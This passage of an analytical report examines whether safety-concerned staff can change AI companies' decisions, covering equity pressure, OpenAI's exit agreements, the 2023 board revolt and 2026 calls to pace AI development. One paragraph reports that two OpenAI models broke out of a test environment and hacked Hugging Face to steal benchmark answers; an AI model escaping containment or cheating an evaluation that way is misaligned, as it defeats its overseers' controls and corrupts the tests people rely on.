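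Ngo believes the same thing happened on a larger scale at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Safety researchers there helped build the first chatbots and described the work as safety research. At OpenAI, they worked on WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet, partly on the grounds that a model that could look things up would be more honest. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. He thinks such reasoning is easy to distort because it depends on guesses about what would happen otherwise, and a researcher can nearly always imagine a future in which the exciting project reduces risk.

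Ngo offers one test for telling rationalisation from honest error. Some researchers defended their work on language models by arguing that it was safer than reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its successes. But safety researchers at all three companies first made language models larger and then added reinforcement learning based on human ratings. Ngo takes this as significant evidence that the original argument was insincere. It could also show that different researchers held different views, or that they changed their minds for good reasons. Paul Christiano, whom Ngo criticises by name, maintains that reinforcement learning from human ratings was not very important to ChatGPT's success.

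Safety-minded staff had a great deal of influence in the early years, when the companies were small, but if Ngo is right, they used much of it to speed up the technology that worried them. In that case, those years were not the golden age that Elmore describes.

A company can also redirect people's work without changing their beliefs. Leogao reports that alignment research at OpenAI gets a huge boost if its backers can argue that it will make models more capable or prevent an embarrassing failure in a current product. Researchers choose their projects accordingly, and may spend most of their week on current systems even if they are as worried as ever about future ones.

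People have trouble detecting their own drift because it feels the same as learning. Carlsmith expected this problem before joining Anthropic. He had already published many of his core views on AI, so he and others can compare them with his later ones, and he planned to stay in touch with people who see AI differently. But he declined to promise that his views would not move towards his colleagues', because he had no strong reason to mistrust his future conclusions. A commenter called Jason, replying to Elmore, suggested that employees also live well below their salary, keep friends outside the company, and announce in advance which events would make them consider leaving. Jason suspects that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true of everyone. Experiments on conformity give his suspicion some support.

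### Pay and shares

AI companies give researchers much of their pay in shares that vest over several years, meaning researchers own the shares only after staying for a set time. Researchers who resign or are dismissed lose their unvested shares, and a slower product release may reduce the value of the rest.

According to the forum post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, OpenAI used to threaten to take all of a departing employee's equity, including shares they had already earned, unless they signed a non-disparagement agreement. Altman apologised and said he had not known this was happening. Such a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

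It is less clear how far shares change what people believe. When a reader asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable accepting them, an Anthropic employee replied that they had pledged half of their own shares to charity and could not remember ever thinking about the shares' value when arguing for something that would cost the company money. Giving the shares away would not have removed the bias, because other employees plan to give far larger sums to similar causes, and the employee would still have had an altruistic reason to want Anthropic to prosper. The employee thought that a person's social and professional surroundings distort their judgement much more than shares do, and that even the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco has perhaps ten times the effect.

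Another reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them, and the employee agreed that this was a risk, so self-reports can't settle whether the company changes its employees' views. Leogao guesses that many senior people at OpenAI no longer work for money, and that very able people who care mainly about money leave after a few years to retire or found a company. Unvested shares probably do more to keep people from speaking or leaving than to change their opinions, because people can easily see what they would lose and can stay or keep quiet without deceiving themselves.

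### Information in separate teams

Employees may also stay calm because none of them knows enough to be alarmed. In Kovařík's example, recognising a danger requires knowing three facts, and three teams that rarely talk each know a different one. Even if one team understood the whole danger, other employees could stay calm if that team was isolated and had too little money to keep its members for long.

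Leogao doubts that deliberate secrecy explains much at OpenAI, at least so far. Like Rohin Shah, leogao thinks information spreads poorly in any large company by default, and adds that even when teams do talk, changing what they are doing often takes someone senior. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, calls the company "highly secretive" in TechSpot's *Former OpenAI staffer reveals culture of secrecy, speed, and X obsession*, but that could mean secrecy toward outsiders rather than staff. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped guaranteeing all cleared staff access to the unredacted Risk Reports, which is a clearer case of limits on information within a company.

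### Responsible employees in an irresponsible company

Kovařík combines several of these mechanisms into a general argument. He imagines a company with only two options. Option A has a 10% chance of destroying the world and no benefits. Option B would certainly lose the company 20% of its market share. A company that cared only about money would treat the end of the world as no worse than bankruptcy, because either way it loses everything it has. Option A would then cost it 10% of its value on average, and option B about 20% if its value follows its market share. It would choose A, even though every employee might prefer B.

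Selective hiring and separated information could cause this by leaving employees mistaken about the danger. But the company could still choose A even if employees understood the danger perfectly. If it fires or sidelines objectors and replaces them with people who comply, each employee can see that objecting on their own would achieve nothing.

Suppose 100 employees of an AI company privately want it to delay a release. Each has unvested shares worth $1 million and would pay $400,000 to get the delay. If fewer than 30 object, the company releases the model on time and dismisses the objectors, who lose their shares. If 30 or more object, the company needs to keep them, so it delays the release and punishes nobody.

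Silence is stable because an employee who objects alone loses $1 million and the release goes ahead anyway. Mass objection is also stable. If all 100 employees object, the company delays the release and punishes no one, so an employee who dropped out would gain nothing. The delay is worth $40 million to the group and would cost them nothing if they all objected, yet they can remain silent indefinitely, and an outsider might conclude that they don't care.

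The group has trouble getting from silence to objection because each member has to guess what the others will do. One person's objection changes the result only if exactly 29 others object, and it costs that person $1 million in shares if fewer do. An employee might see a 70% chance that at least 30 others will object, a 10% chance that exactly 29 will, and a 20% chance that fewer will. If she objects, the chance of changing the result is worth $40,000 to her on average, but the chance of losing her shares costs her $200,000 on average. She therefore keeps quiet, although she thinks the protest would have an 80% chance of success if she joined it, and if the others reason the same way, nobody objects.

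Attrition can make success impossible. If 75 of the 100 resign and their replacements are happy with the schedule, the remaining 25 can't reach the threshold, however brave they are.

The example leaves out people who would object on principle whatever the consequences, and a few of them could give others the confidence to follow. Kovařík himself advises people not to go along with things they oppose, because replacing them is costly for the company. He offers his mechanisms as proof that such a company is possible. He thinks they play some role in real AI companies, but doesn't claim to know how large that role is or what their overall effect is.

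One commenter on Kovařík's post thought another explanation was at least as important. Employees may support a risky decision because they believe that if their company failed, a more reckless competitor would gain power. In that case the company is doing what its employees want. The commenter found it worrying that people at so many companies believe their own would use power best, since they can't all be right.

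### Replies

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt told Elmore that her advice was at minimum overstated, and that the claim that people at AI companies inevitably become corrupt did not match his impression of them. He agreed that ties to a company can discourage people from speaking out, but thought this was a bigger problem for people who want jobs in AI policy, and saw it as a reason for some, but not all, concerned people to keep their distance. Working at a lab can also make a person better informed and more credible in public. Elmore replied that society's moral view of AI matters more than technical papers, and that she would not give up a clear public message for them. They disagree mainly about what would make AI safer, and could still disagree even if they knew exactly how many employees their companies had changed.

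Jason asked who would replace concerned employees if they all resigned, and whether the companies would get worse. Elmore expected almost nothing to change inside the companies. A reader asked why companies pay such high salaries to people who make no difference. Another reader answered that these employees may be very good at building profitable AI and still have no effect on how careful the company is.

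A commenter on Ellen's post thought replacement would do more damage than Ellen expected, because the new people would on average be less skilled and less concerned about safety. The commenter also argued that beliefs within an organisation tend to converge over time, so it matters whether anyone inside argues for caution, and that colleagues find it harder to dismiss a worried engineer than someone whose whole job is safety. 80,000 Hours also rejected Ellen's conclusion and said that a job at a lab, even outside the safety teams, can be the best step for some people. Ellen wanted people to consider the decision as a community, because if organisations concerned about AI stopped recommending these jobs, the companies would lose an endorsement as well as some applicants. Ellen was willing to accept that the labs would then have less talented staff.

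Leogao's account of why worried colleagues left weakens one part of Kovařík's argument. Leogao knows of only one person at OpenAI who was arguably dismissed for acting on fears of extinction, Aschenbrenner, and calls the circumstances complicated. Most of the others felt sidelined or unhappy and chose to leave. If objectors are more likely to be sidelined than dismissed, they stand to lose less than the example assumes. If a failed protest would cost the hesitant employee $100,000 in lost prospects but none of her shares, her average loss falls to $20,000, half of what she stands to gain, and she objects. However, if she later feels so sidelined that she resigns, she still gives up her unvested shares, and the company has one fewer critic even though it dismissed no one.

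## The view that influence is open only to exceptional people

Someone can think that AI companies change most of their employees and still accept that a few employees have changed their companies. One explanation is that those few could resist pressures that most people can't. The argument has four steps:

1. Some insiders have made their companies act differently.
2. They managed it by holding out against the pay, colleagues and managers that sway most people.
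3. Their success is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary recruit would achieve.
4. A plan to make AI companies safer by sending concerned people into them is unreliable if it needs people like that, because they are rare and hard to identify in advance.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes nearly all of this argument in 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*. He thinks that even a completely trustworthy person would probably be making a mistake by helping to build more powerful models in the hope of being a good influence, and that people shouldn't trust themselves to carry out such a plan. He says few of them would still be the same person when they left after three years. He makes exceptions for real safety work, and for jobs at Anthropic if the recruit investigates the company independently and would quit at once if it asked for something harmful. His evidence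 is mostly his own impression of how large organisations affect people, and he concedes that some of it may not apply to a company as new as OpenAI.

On Joe Rogero's account, a successful whistleblower at an AI company would need seniority and good timing as well as courage. Some lab employees say privately that they will raise the alarm if they see imminent danger. In *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, Rogero answers that companies will reserve the most important information for senior researchers. A whistleblower will probably get only one chance, because the company will then keep them away from sensitive work. There may also be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious to outsiders, so an employee who waits for unmistakable evidence may wait too long.

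### The traits that 80,000 Hours looks for

According to 80,000 Hours, people will do more good at an AI company if they understand the risks very well, question the effects of their own work, follow strict security practices, and are financially and psychologically prepared to leave. They should also be less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure, so that they keep their principles while staying open to good arguments. Those who hope to persuade decision-makers also need good social skills.

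This standard is less demanding than the argument from exceptional people suggests. 80,000 Hours offers the traits as signs of a good fit, and about half of people are less sensitive to pressure than average. Some of the traits also depend on circumstances. Savings and friends outside the company make it easier for anyone to leave. Staying alert is partly a habit. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing jobs to try out for other roles, and it advises employees to act if their work changes in a way that defeats their purpose.

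But people are poor judges of how well they would resist pressure. Most have never had to give up a large sum or lose their colleagues' approval for a principle, so they have little experience to go on. Someone with a job offer also has a reason to conclude they are tough enough to accept it. Jason, the commenter who replied to Elmore, suggested that people systematically underestimate how much money, power and prestige will influence their beliefs.

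The psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning found a similar gap in a 2000 study, *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*. They asked students whether they would buy a flower at an upcoming charity sale. About 83% said they would, and the students expected on average that 56% of their peers would, but only 43% did. Buying a flower is very different from risking a career, but the students misjudged themselves even in a familiar situation with little at stake. They predicted other people's behaviour better than their own, which suggests that a prospective insider should ask people who know them well how they would act.

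Even a fairly good self-assessment can mislead if the trait is rare. Suppose 20 of 200 recruits are resilient, and 18 of those 20 describe themselves that way. If half of the other 180 do too, 108 people will call themselves resilient, but only 18 of them, or one in six, will be right.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The best-documented case for this view is OpenAI's threat to take vested equity from departing employees who wouldn't sign a non-disparagement agreement. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported the threat on 17 May 2024. According to the part of her article that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, the agreement banned criticism for life, and even admitting that it existed would break it. People who signed the agreement and then broke it could also lose their equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

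According to Piper's second report, reproduced on the site North County Cruisers, OpenAI's separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When employees asked for more time to consult a lawyer, OpenAI pushed back, and it warned one of them that refusing to sign "could impact your equity".

Most people gave in. When one person refused and sought legal advice, OpenAI made a different threat, to exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional events at which employees of a private company can sell their shares. OpenAI could then truthfully say it had not taken his shares, although he might never be able to sell them.

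Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI by 18 April 2024. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence. He gave up his equity by refusing to sign away his right to criticise the company in future, though he didn't yet know what he would want to say. In *simeon_c's Shortform*, the forum user simeon_c suggested that funders repay some of the loss and asked how large it was. Kokotajlo replied that the equity was hard to value but probably came to at least 85% of his family's net worth. The confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still limited what he could say, and he was unsure whether the sacrifice was worth it. He added that his family was doing fine.

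Sam Altman apologized the day after Piper's first report. According to Engadget's *Sam Altman is ‘embarrassed’ that OpenAI threatened to revoke equity* (2024), he said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He added that the company had been fixing its exit paperwork for about a month, and invited worried former employees to contact him.

Piper's second report, on 22 May, included documents that cast doubt on Altman's claim that he hadn't known about the threat. Altman had signed incorporation papers in April 2023 that gave the company wide powers to cancel former employees' equity or stop them selling it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter containing the threat. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. OpenAI did not answer Piper's question about whether the papers contradicted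 Altman's claim.

On 23 May, OpenAI told its former employees that it had not cancelled their vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. NBC Los Angeles reports that the release excluded agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes the release as covering "a majority" of past employees. OpenAI also removed the clause from its standard exit papers and said it was "incredibly sorry" for not changing the language sooner.

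Piper thought this was a large improvement but noted that OpenAI had not promised to let its critics take part in share sales. A spokesperson said only that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price, wherever they worked next, and that the company didn't expect this to change.

### One refusal or a week of publicity

The timing suggests that publicity was the main reason for the change. The provision had existed since 2019, and OpenAI released most of its former employees from it within a week of the first report. The company had responded to the private refusal that Piper describes by making another threat.

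If Altman and Kwon were right about when OpenAI began to fix its paperwork, employees who left later might have received better terms anyway. That work began around the time Kokotajlo left, so his refusal may have prompted it, but the public record doesn't show whether it did. OpenAI's general offer to people who had already signed came only after Vox published the story.

Kokotajlo probably contributed to the publicity. His estimate of 85% spread widely on social media and made the cost of refusing easy to understand. simeon_c, who says the original post took ten minutes to write, thinks the discussion may plausibly have prompted Piper's reporting, though Piper does not confirm this in the thread. Other people also took part, including the former employees who gave Vox their documents and the one who got legal advice and fought the terms.

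OpenAI's current staff had their own reason to object, because the same provision threatened their shares. Piper's sources described a "firestorm" inside the company, and Bloomberg reports that employees raised concerns after the first article. An issue that affected almost everyone's pay would be hard for leaders to ignore. An insider who wants more safety tests can't usually count on such broad support.

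The company changed a written rule as a result, but the rule covered criticism of the company rather than testing or releasing models. Kokotajlo had also resigned before the change. His case therefore shows what one person's costly exit can contribute, but it is weaker evidence about what a resilient employee can achieve by staying.

The sums at stake have since grown. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, reports that this average was the highest of any technology start-up in history and that OpenAI had about 4,000 employees. An employee today may need more resolve, or more savings, to put their shares at risk.

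### Joseph Rotblat at Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat resisted a different kind of pressure when he left the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He described this in *Leaving the Bomb Project*, a 1985 essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had been working in Britain, came to the project's Los Alamos laboratory early in 1944 because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In March, he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. When Rotblat learned late that year that the Germans had abandoned their bomb programme, he asked to leave.

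Security officers had a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to pass atomic secrets to the Soviets. He showed that the accusations were worthless, but the laboratory's intelligence chief still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat and James Chadwick, who led the British scientists there, agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. A box of his research notes and letters disappeared on the train to New York, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

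Rotblat left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience while under suspicion of spying, and the project continued without him. His colleagues couldn't follow his example because they didn't know his reasons, though some later objected to using the bomb. His influence came later, from outside the project, mainly through the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from rival countries discussed how to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

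Kokotajlo and Rotblat both gave up something that most people would have kept, but Kokotajlo could tell the public that he had refused to sign, while Rotblat had to hide his reasons. Such acts may require unusual strength of character, but that doesn't guarantee that they change anything.

### Whether ordinary recruits should give up

The known cases are a biased sample, because journalists write about people who give up a fortune but seldom about an engineer who gets a better test added to a release process. Suppose that 20 of 200 concerned recruits are exceptionally resilient. Five of these 20 win a change through open conflict, and 18 of the other 180 win one through quiet work. If the public hears about all five conflicts but only one of the quiet successes, exceptional people will appear to account for five of six successes, even though ordinary recruits account for 18 of the actual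 23.

In this example, a resilient recruit has a 25% chance of success and an ordinary recruit has a 10% chance, but ordinary recruits achieve more in total because there are more of them. Different assumptions would give a different answer, so a list of famous cases can't show how rare successful insiders are.

A team may also need only a few exceptional members, as in Neel Nanda's account of Google DeepMind. He told 80,000 Hours that a small engineering team there speeds up the safety researchers' experiments, and that a good engineer can contribute to such work without knowing much about machine learning. He also advises outside researchers to contact recent recruits, who have more time than the leaders and can pass on promising work. These jobs require competence but not a willingness to lose a large sum of money.

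One person's exceptional act can also make things easier for people who are less brave. After May 2024, people leaving OpenAI no longer had to choose, as Kokotajlo had, between protecting their shares and being free to criticise the company. If a few unusual people can remove an obstacle permanently, a plan doesn't need a steady supply of them. The gain is less secure if the company can replace one threat with another, as OpenAI did when it went from threatening to cancel shares to threatening to block their sale.

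Employees need less toughness to object alongside many others than to object alone. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, was among 1,386 people who signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes her guess that the signers made up 8–10% of staff at the leading labs. Signing with so many others may not protect people who are prominent for other reasons, though. OpenAI later dismissed Wang and two colleagues. They say it punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

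Companies and governments can also reduce the pressure itself. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful models to retaliate against employees who assess catastrophic risks and report such dangers to the authorities. The forum post *Pay risk evaluators in cash, not equity* argues that people who judge a model's dangers shouldn't lose money when their findings delay it. A counterargument in the discussion is that if every evaluator were incorruptible, paying them in shares would have an advantage, because a warning that cost them money would be more convincing. Kokotajlo's refusal attracted attention partly for this reason. But a company that can't tell in advance who is incorruptible would be safer paying cash.

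### Evidence that would decide the matter

To test this view fairly, researchers would need to follow everyone who joins an AI company to make it safer, including those who fail, leave or lose interest. They would need to measure each person's resilience at the start, preferably by asking people who know them, and record their savings, seniority and allies. They could then count the lasting changes each person helped to win. The view would be largely right if a small, resilient minority won most of these changes, even compared with colleagues who had similar jobs and savings. It would be wrong if ordinary members of a well-led safety team did about as well.

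OpenAI's reversal provides a rougher test, because it suddenly made criticism less risky for people who had already left. If they had kept quiet mainly for lack of courage, few should have spoken up afterwards. William Saunders, who had worked on the superalignment team, resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when asked why, according to *OpenAI Exodus*. In June, he joined Kokotajlo and others in signing an open letter calling for AI company employees to be free to warn the public. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports the group's complaint that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop workers from voicing concerns.

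Saunders's character presumably hadn't changed much in four months, so his case suggests that circumstances matter. Counting everyone who left OpenAI and comparing what they said before and after the release would give much stronger evidence. The comparison would have to allow for growing press interest over the same weeks and the possibility that Kokotajlo's example gave others courage.

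## Whether staff acting together can change a decision

An employee who objects alone can lose a great deal without changing anything, but no AI company could dismiss most of its staff and keep operating. If employees have the bargaining power that Roy Bahat describes, it should be clearest when they act together. Apart from the Google protests over military work, the main cases are the November 2023 revolt at OpenAI and the campaign for slower AI development that began across several companies in July 2026.

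### Counting protests

The researchers Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan helped build Collective Action in Tech, a public archive of petitions, open letters, walkouts, strikes and union drives by technology workers. Its entries record who took part, at which company, over what grievance and in what form, but not the results. The archive can therefore show how often tech workers act together, but not how often it works, which an insider would rather know.

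To get a success rate, someone would have to research each case again and decide what counts as success. Suppose staff start 100 petitions. Managers respond to 20 of them with a promise, keep eight of those promises, and are still keeping five two years later. The success rate is then 20%, 8% or 5%, depending on the definition. All three figures would leave out private appeals.

*The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, a chapter also by Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, divides the handling of a harm into three steps: somebody identifies it, somebody with authority decides what to do, and the organisation responds. Workers claim a say in this because the technology affects them too, because they made it, and because they know it better than outsiders. The division is useful here because staff can persuade their leaders that a danger exists, and even win a promise, but still be disappointed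 by what the company does.

### OpenAI, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors pressed for his return over the weekend, as did Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company. The board refused and on Sunday night appointed Emmett Shear as interim chief executive.

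On Monday, employees published a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had left in protest. They wrote that they might otherwise move to Microsoft. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and only one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him kept a seat.

The order of events suggests that pressure from staff was decisive. Investors and Microsoft had already tried and failed to change the board's mind by Sunday night, but the board conceded within two days of the staff's letter. This may be the clearest case of employees reversing a decision by the people with formal authority over their company.

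But the circumstances were very unusual. Microsoft had offered jobs at matching pay to everyone who wanted to leave, and it already had a licence to OpenAI's technology. The employees could therefore have moved together, kept their income and continued much the same work. The offer removed most of the financial risk that had silenced the 100 employees in the earlier example.

Many employees also had money at stake if Altman stayed away. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. His removal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he returned. Senior managers also sided with the staff. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer and briefly the interim chief executive, signed the letter, as did Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal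 three days earlier. The staff defeated four directors with the help of their managers, their investors and the company's largest partner.

Employees probably felt less strongly than the number of signatures suggests. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, has given some support to Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of pressure to sign. In a podcast interview in May 2024, she said that staff had been led to believe that either Altman came back at once or the company would collapse, and that some were afraid to oppose him. As a party to the dispute, Toner had reasons to see it this way, but employees certainly had little information, since the board had told them almost nothing about why it acted.

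Testimony published since then shows that the directors badly misjudged the staff. Sutskever testified in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He described a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors, in which he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Much of his evidence had come from Murati. He said he hadn't expected employees to cheer the dismissal, but he hadn't expected them "to feel strongly either way". If the board had foreseen the revolt, it might have explained its decision to the staff first, or might not have dismissed Altman at all.

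People disagree about whether Altman's return made OpenAI less safe. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed his dismissal for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. Toner says Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. His return meets all three tests of staff influence, though the staff overrode the board without having seen its evidence. It would probably not have happened without them, the company carried it out, and Altman still runs OpenAI.

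The tactic would be harder to repeat over a safety dispute. Suppose most of OpenAI's researchers threatened to resign unless the company delayed a dangerous model. Rivals would hire them to build competing models, so the researchers most worried about a race might not want to carry out their threat. A long delay could also reduce the value of their shares, whereas bringing Altman back protected it. The company could expect some of them to give in, and it would know that few investors supported them.

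### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automating AI research could speed up development until nobody could understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. A day later, Mowshowitz reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counted 1,224 signers. The total later passed 1,300.

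Many senior people signed the letter alongside staff. A copy of the list of signatories by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, includes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Neel Nanda, Rohin Shah and Joe Carlsmith also signed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report published by ABC7.

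Leaders had also reached similar positions before the letter appeared. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic had called on 4 June for a globally coordinated way to pause development. The day after the letter was published, Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. The letter is therefore weak evidence that staff can change a company's position, because its signers were asking the government for something that at least two of their employers wanted, and one of those employers had helped word the request.

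The employers had reasons of their own. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the benchmark they were being tested on. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. No petition had brought about such a pause, but this one shows that a company can stop when it is sufficiently alarmed, even though its rivals carry on.

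The government had also become less predictable. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that export controls had taken two of Anthropic's new models off the market for several weeks, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its own. A company in that position might prefer agreed rules for commercial reasons, whatever its employees thought.

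The request was modest, which helps explain why so many people signed. Mowshowitz admired the drafting, which separated preparing to slow down from slowing down, used "pacing" rather than "pause", and did not spell out the danger of extinction. Someone who thought a slowdown premature could still sign. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one.

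By signing the letter, more than 1,000 people at these companies publicly supported preparing for a slowdown, which many observers would not have predicted a year earlier. In 2025, a forum commenter doubted that even 50 lab employees would sign a statement calling for a global stop to AI development. The letter doesn't prove the commenter wrong, because its signers asked for much less.

Even so, the signers were a small minority. Andrew Trask's tally from the evening of publication, cited by Mowshowitz, put them at 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The staff numbers come from LinkedIn, which may count people who don't work at these companies. With Fore's figure of about 4,000 employees, OpenAI's share would be nearly 9%. Either share is far below the 90% or more who signed in November 2023, even though employees have had much longer to sign than the three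 days of that crisis.

Nearly a quarter of the signers on akrolsmir's list, 267 of 1,134, withheld their names. Some may simply value their privacy, but others may have feared their managers, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. If so, fewer people would presumably put their names to a petition that managers disliked.

The letter may have had more effect on employees than on their employers. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at the lab Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A public list of names gives hesitant employees a better idea of how many colleagues share their concern. Four of the people who spoke out individually in September, Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger, Julie Steele and Andreas Kirsch, had signed the letter in July. They might have spoken out without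 the letter, since people who sign letters are more likely to make public statements.

### Jacob Coxon and the appeals for a pause

Coxon, a researcher who worked on the early training of models, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In seven posts on X, he accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of racing towards AI that improves itself. He wrote that many OpenAI employees hadn't grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the danger but believed that somebody less careful would get there first. According to the Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he wanted agreements between US labs and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable, and he wanted researchers to use the moment to push for different conditions.

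His resignation reached far more people than the letter had. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported an audience of 100 million for his posts within two days. He left two months before any of his equity would have vested, and told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". As with Daniel Kokotajlo, his financial sacrifice made the warning harder to dismiss.

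Colleagues soon backed Coxon. Hubinger, who leads alignment science work at Anthropic, replied that he was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). In a group chat inside the company, one employee wrote that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying". The New York Times reported the message in an article, republished by The Irish Times, that draws on interviews with a dozen employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google.

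Six of those employees said staff were now urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place. This was a much stronger demand than the one in July, and staff addressed it to their own employers instead of the government. It is unknown how many people made this demand, and the article does not mention any threat to leave if executives refused.

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff tried to make such pressure last. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the group two days after Coxon's resignation. It aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin suggested that people at AI companies consider whether to leave too, and that those who stay ask how to use their leverage. In Hirschman's terms, the group is trying to organise voice when exit has become more credible.

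Executives responded within days. Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they make models more capable. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training.
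2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic to taking the first step regardless of what other companies did. Altman replied in a post the same day that independent evaluators with "employee-like access" were a great idea and that "we will do the same" (Financial Express, *‘We must slow the pace’*, 2026). Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the plan.

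It is unclear whether Coxon and his colleagues prompted the pledges, which came four days after he resigned. In his essay, Amodei attributes his change of mind to the speed at which AI had begun to help build new AI since roughly the summer, and to the Hugging Face incident. He does not mention pressure from staff, although chief executives seldom say that their employees forced them into something. Altman wrote that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", which would put the start of those discussions before the resignation.

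There was also little disagreement for staff to win. According to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed with him. They differed on whether Anthropic should keep building in the meantime, and Amodei did not change his position. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Coxon and the colleagues who spoke up after him most likely affected when the company announced outside evaluators. An executive who had been thinking about evaluators for weeks had a strong reason to announce them while the whole industry was discussing whether his company was reckless. Coxon and his colleagues may also have made the promise firmer. But the staff who appealed to their executives asked for a pause and got outside inspection, which lets a company keep working at full speed.

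Executives had several reasons not to grant the larger request. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Chinese competitors were close behind. People familiar with the matter told the New York Times that the companies also feared breaking competition law if they agreed to slow down together. That fear could explain why they would not arrange a joint pause, but competition law does not stop a company from pausing alone.

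### From the pledge to embedded evaluators

The promise of embedded evaluators, outside safety researchers who work inside a company with some of an employee's access, is specific enough to check. Neither company had carried it out by 29 September, when Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made a further promise by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump now uses "Super Intelligence" as his name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers of control: safeguards on the models, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

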